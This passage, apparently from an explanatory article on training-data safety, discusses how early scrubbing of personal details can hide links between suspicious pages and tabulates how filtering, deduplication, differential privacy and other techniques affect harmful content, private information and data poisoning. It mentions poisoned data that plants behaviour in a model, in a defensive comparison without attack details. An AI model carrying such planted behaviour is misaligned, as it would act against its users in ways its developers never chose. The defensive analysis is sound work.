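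Early scrubbing can also hide clues. An email address that appears on hundreds of suspicious pages could link them to one attacker, but replacing the address with a placeholder removes the link. A developer could preserve it by keeping a keyed hash of each removed address in the restricted log, though this would sacrifice some privacy. If the model will train with differential privacy, the developer also has to account for every step that compares one document with another.

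### Techniques and risks compared

In the table below, "strong" means a proof or several experiments that broadly agree, "moderate" means at least one direct experiment, and "weak" means indirect evidence or reasoning alone.

| Technique | Harmful content | Private information | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful text | Helps remove knowledge (strong); can make toxicity harder to correct (moderate) | No known effect | Helps against openly harmful poison (weak); little help against fluent text (moderate) |
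| Deduplication | No known effect | Helps reduce memorisation (strong); harms a privacy guarantee if done first (strong) | Helps against copies (weak); no help against varied text (moderate) |
| Scrubbing personal details | No known effect | Helps the people whose details it removes (strong); can expose others (moderate) | No known effect |
| Differential privacy | No known effect | Helps (strong) | Helps against a few records (strong) or dozens (moderate); no help against thousands (moderate) |
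| Adding safety examples | Helps (strong) | No known effect | Helps if they contradict the planted behaviour (moderate) |
| Further training on ordinary data | Harms refusals (strong) | Hides some details and exposes others (moderate) | Helps in some cases and harms in others (moderate) |
| Screening for unusual examples | No known effect | Can harm by revealing who is in the data (moderate) | Helps a little (moderate) |
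| Detailed records and raw archives | Help trace the cause (moderate) | Harm if they leak (weak) | Help trace the source (weak) |
| Erasure and retraining | No known effect | Helps the person who asks (strong); can expose others (moderate) | Helps if it removes the poison; harms by destroying evidence (both weak) |
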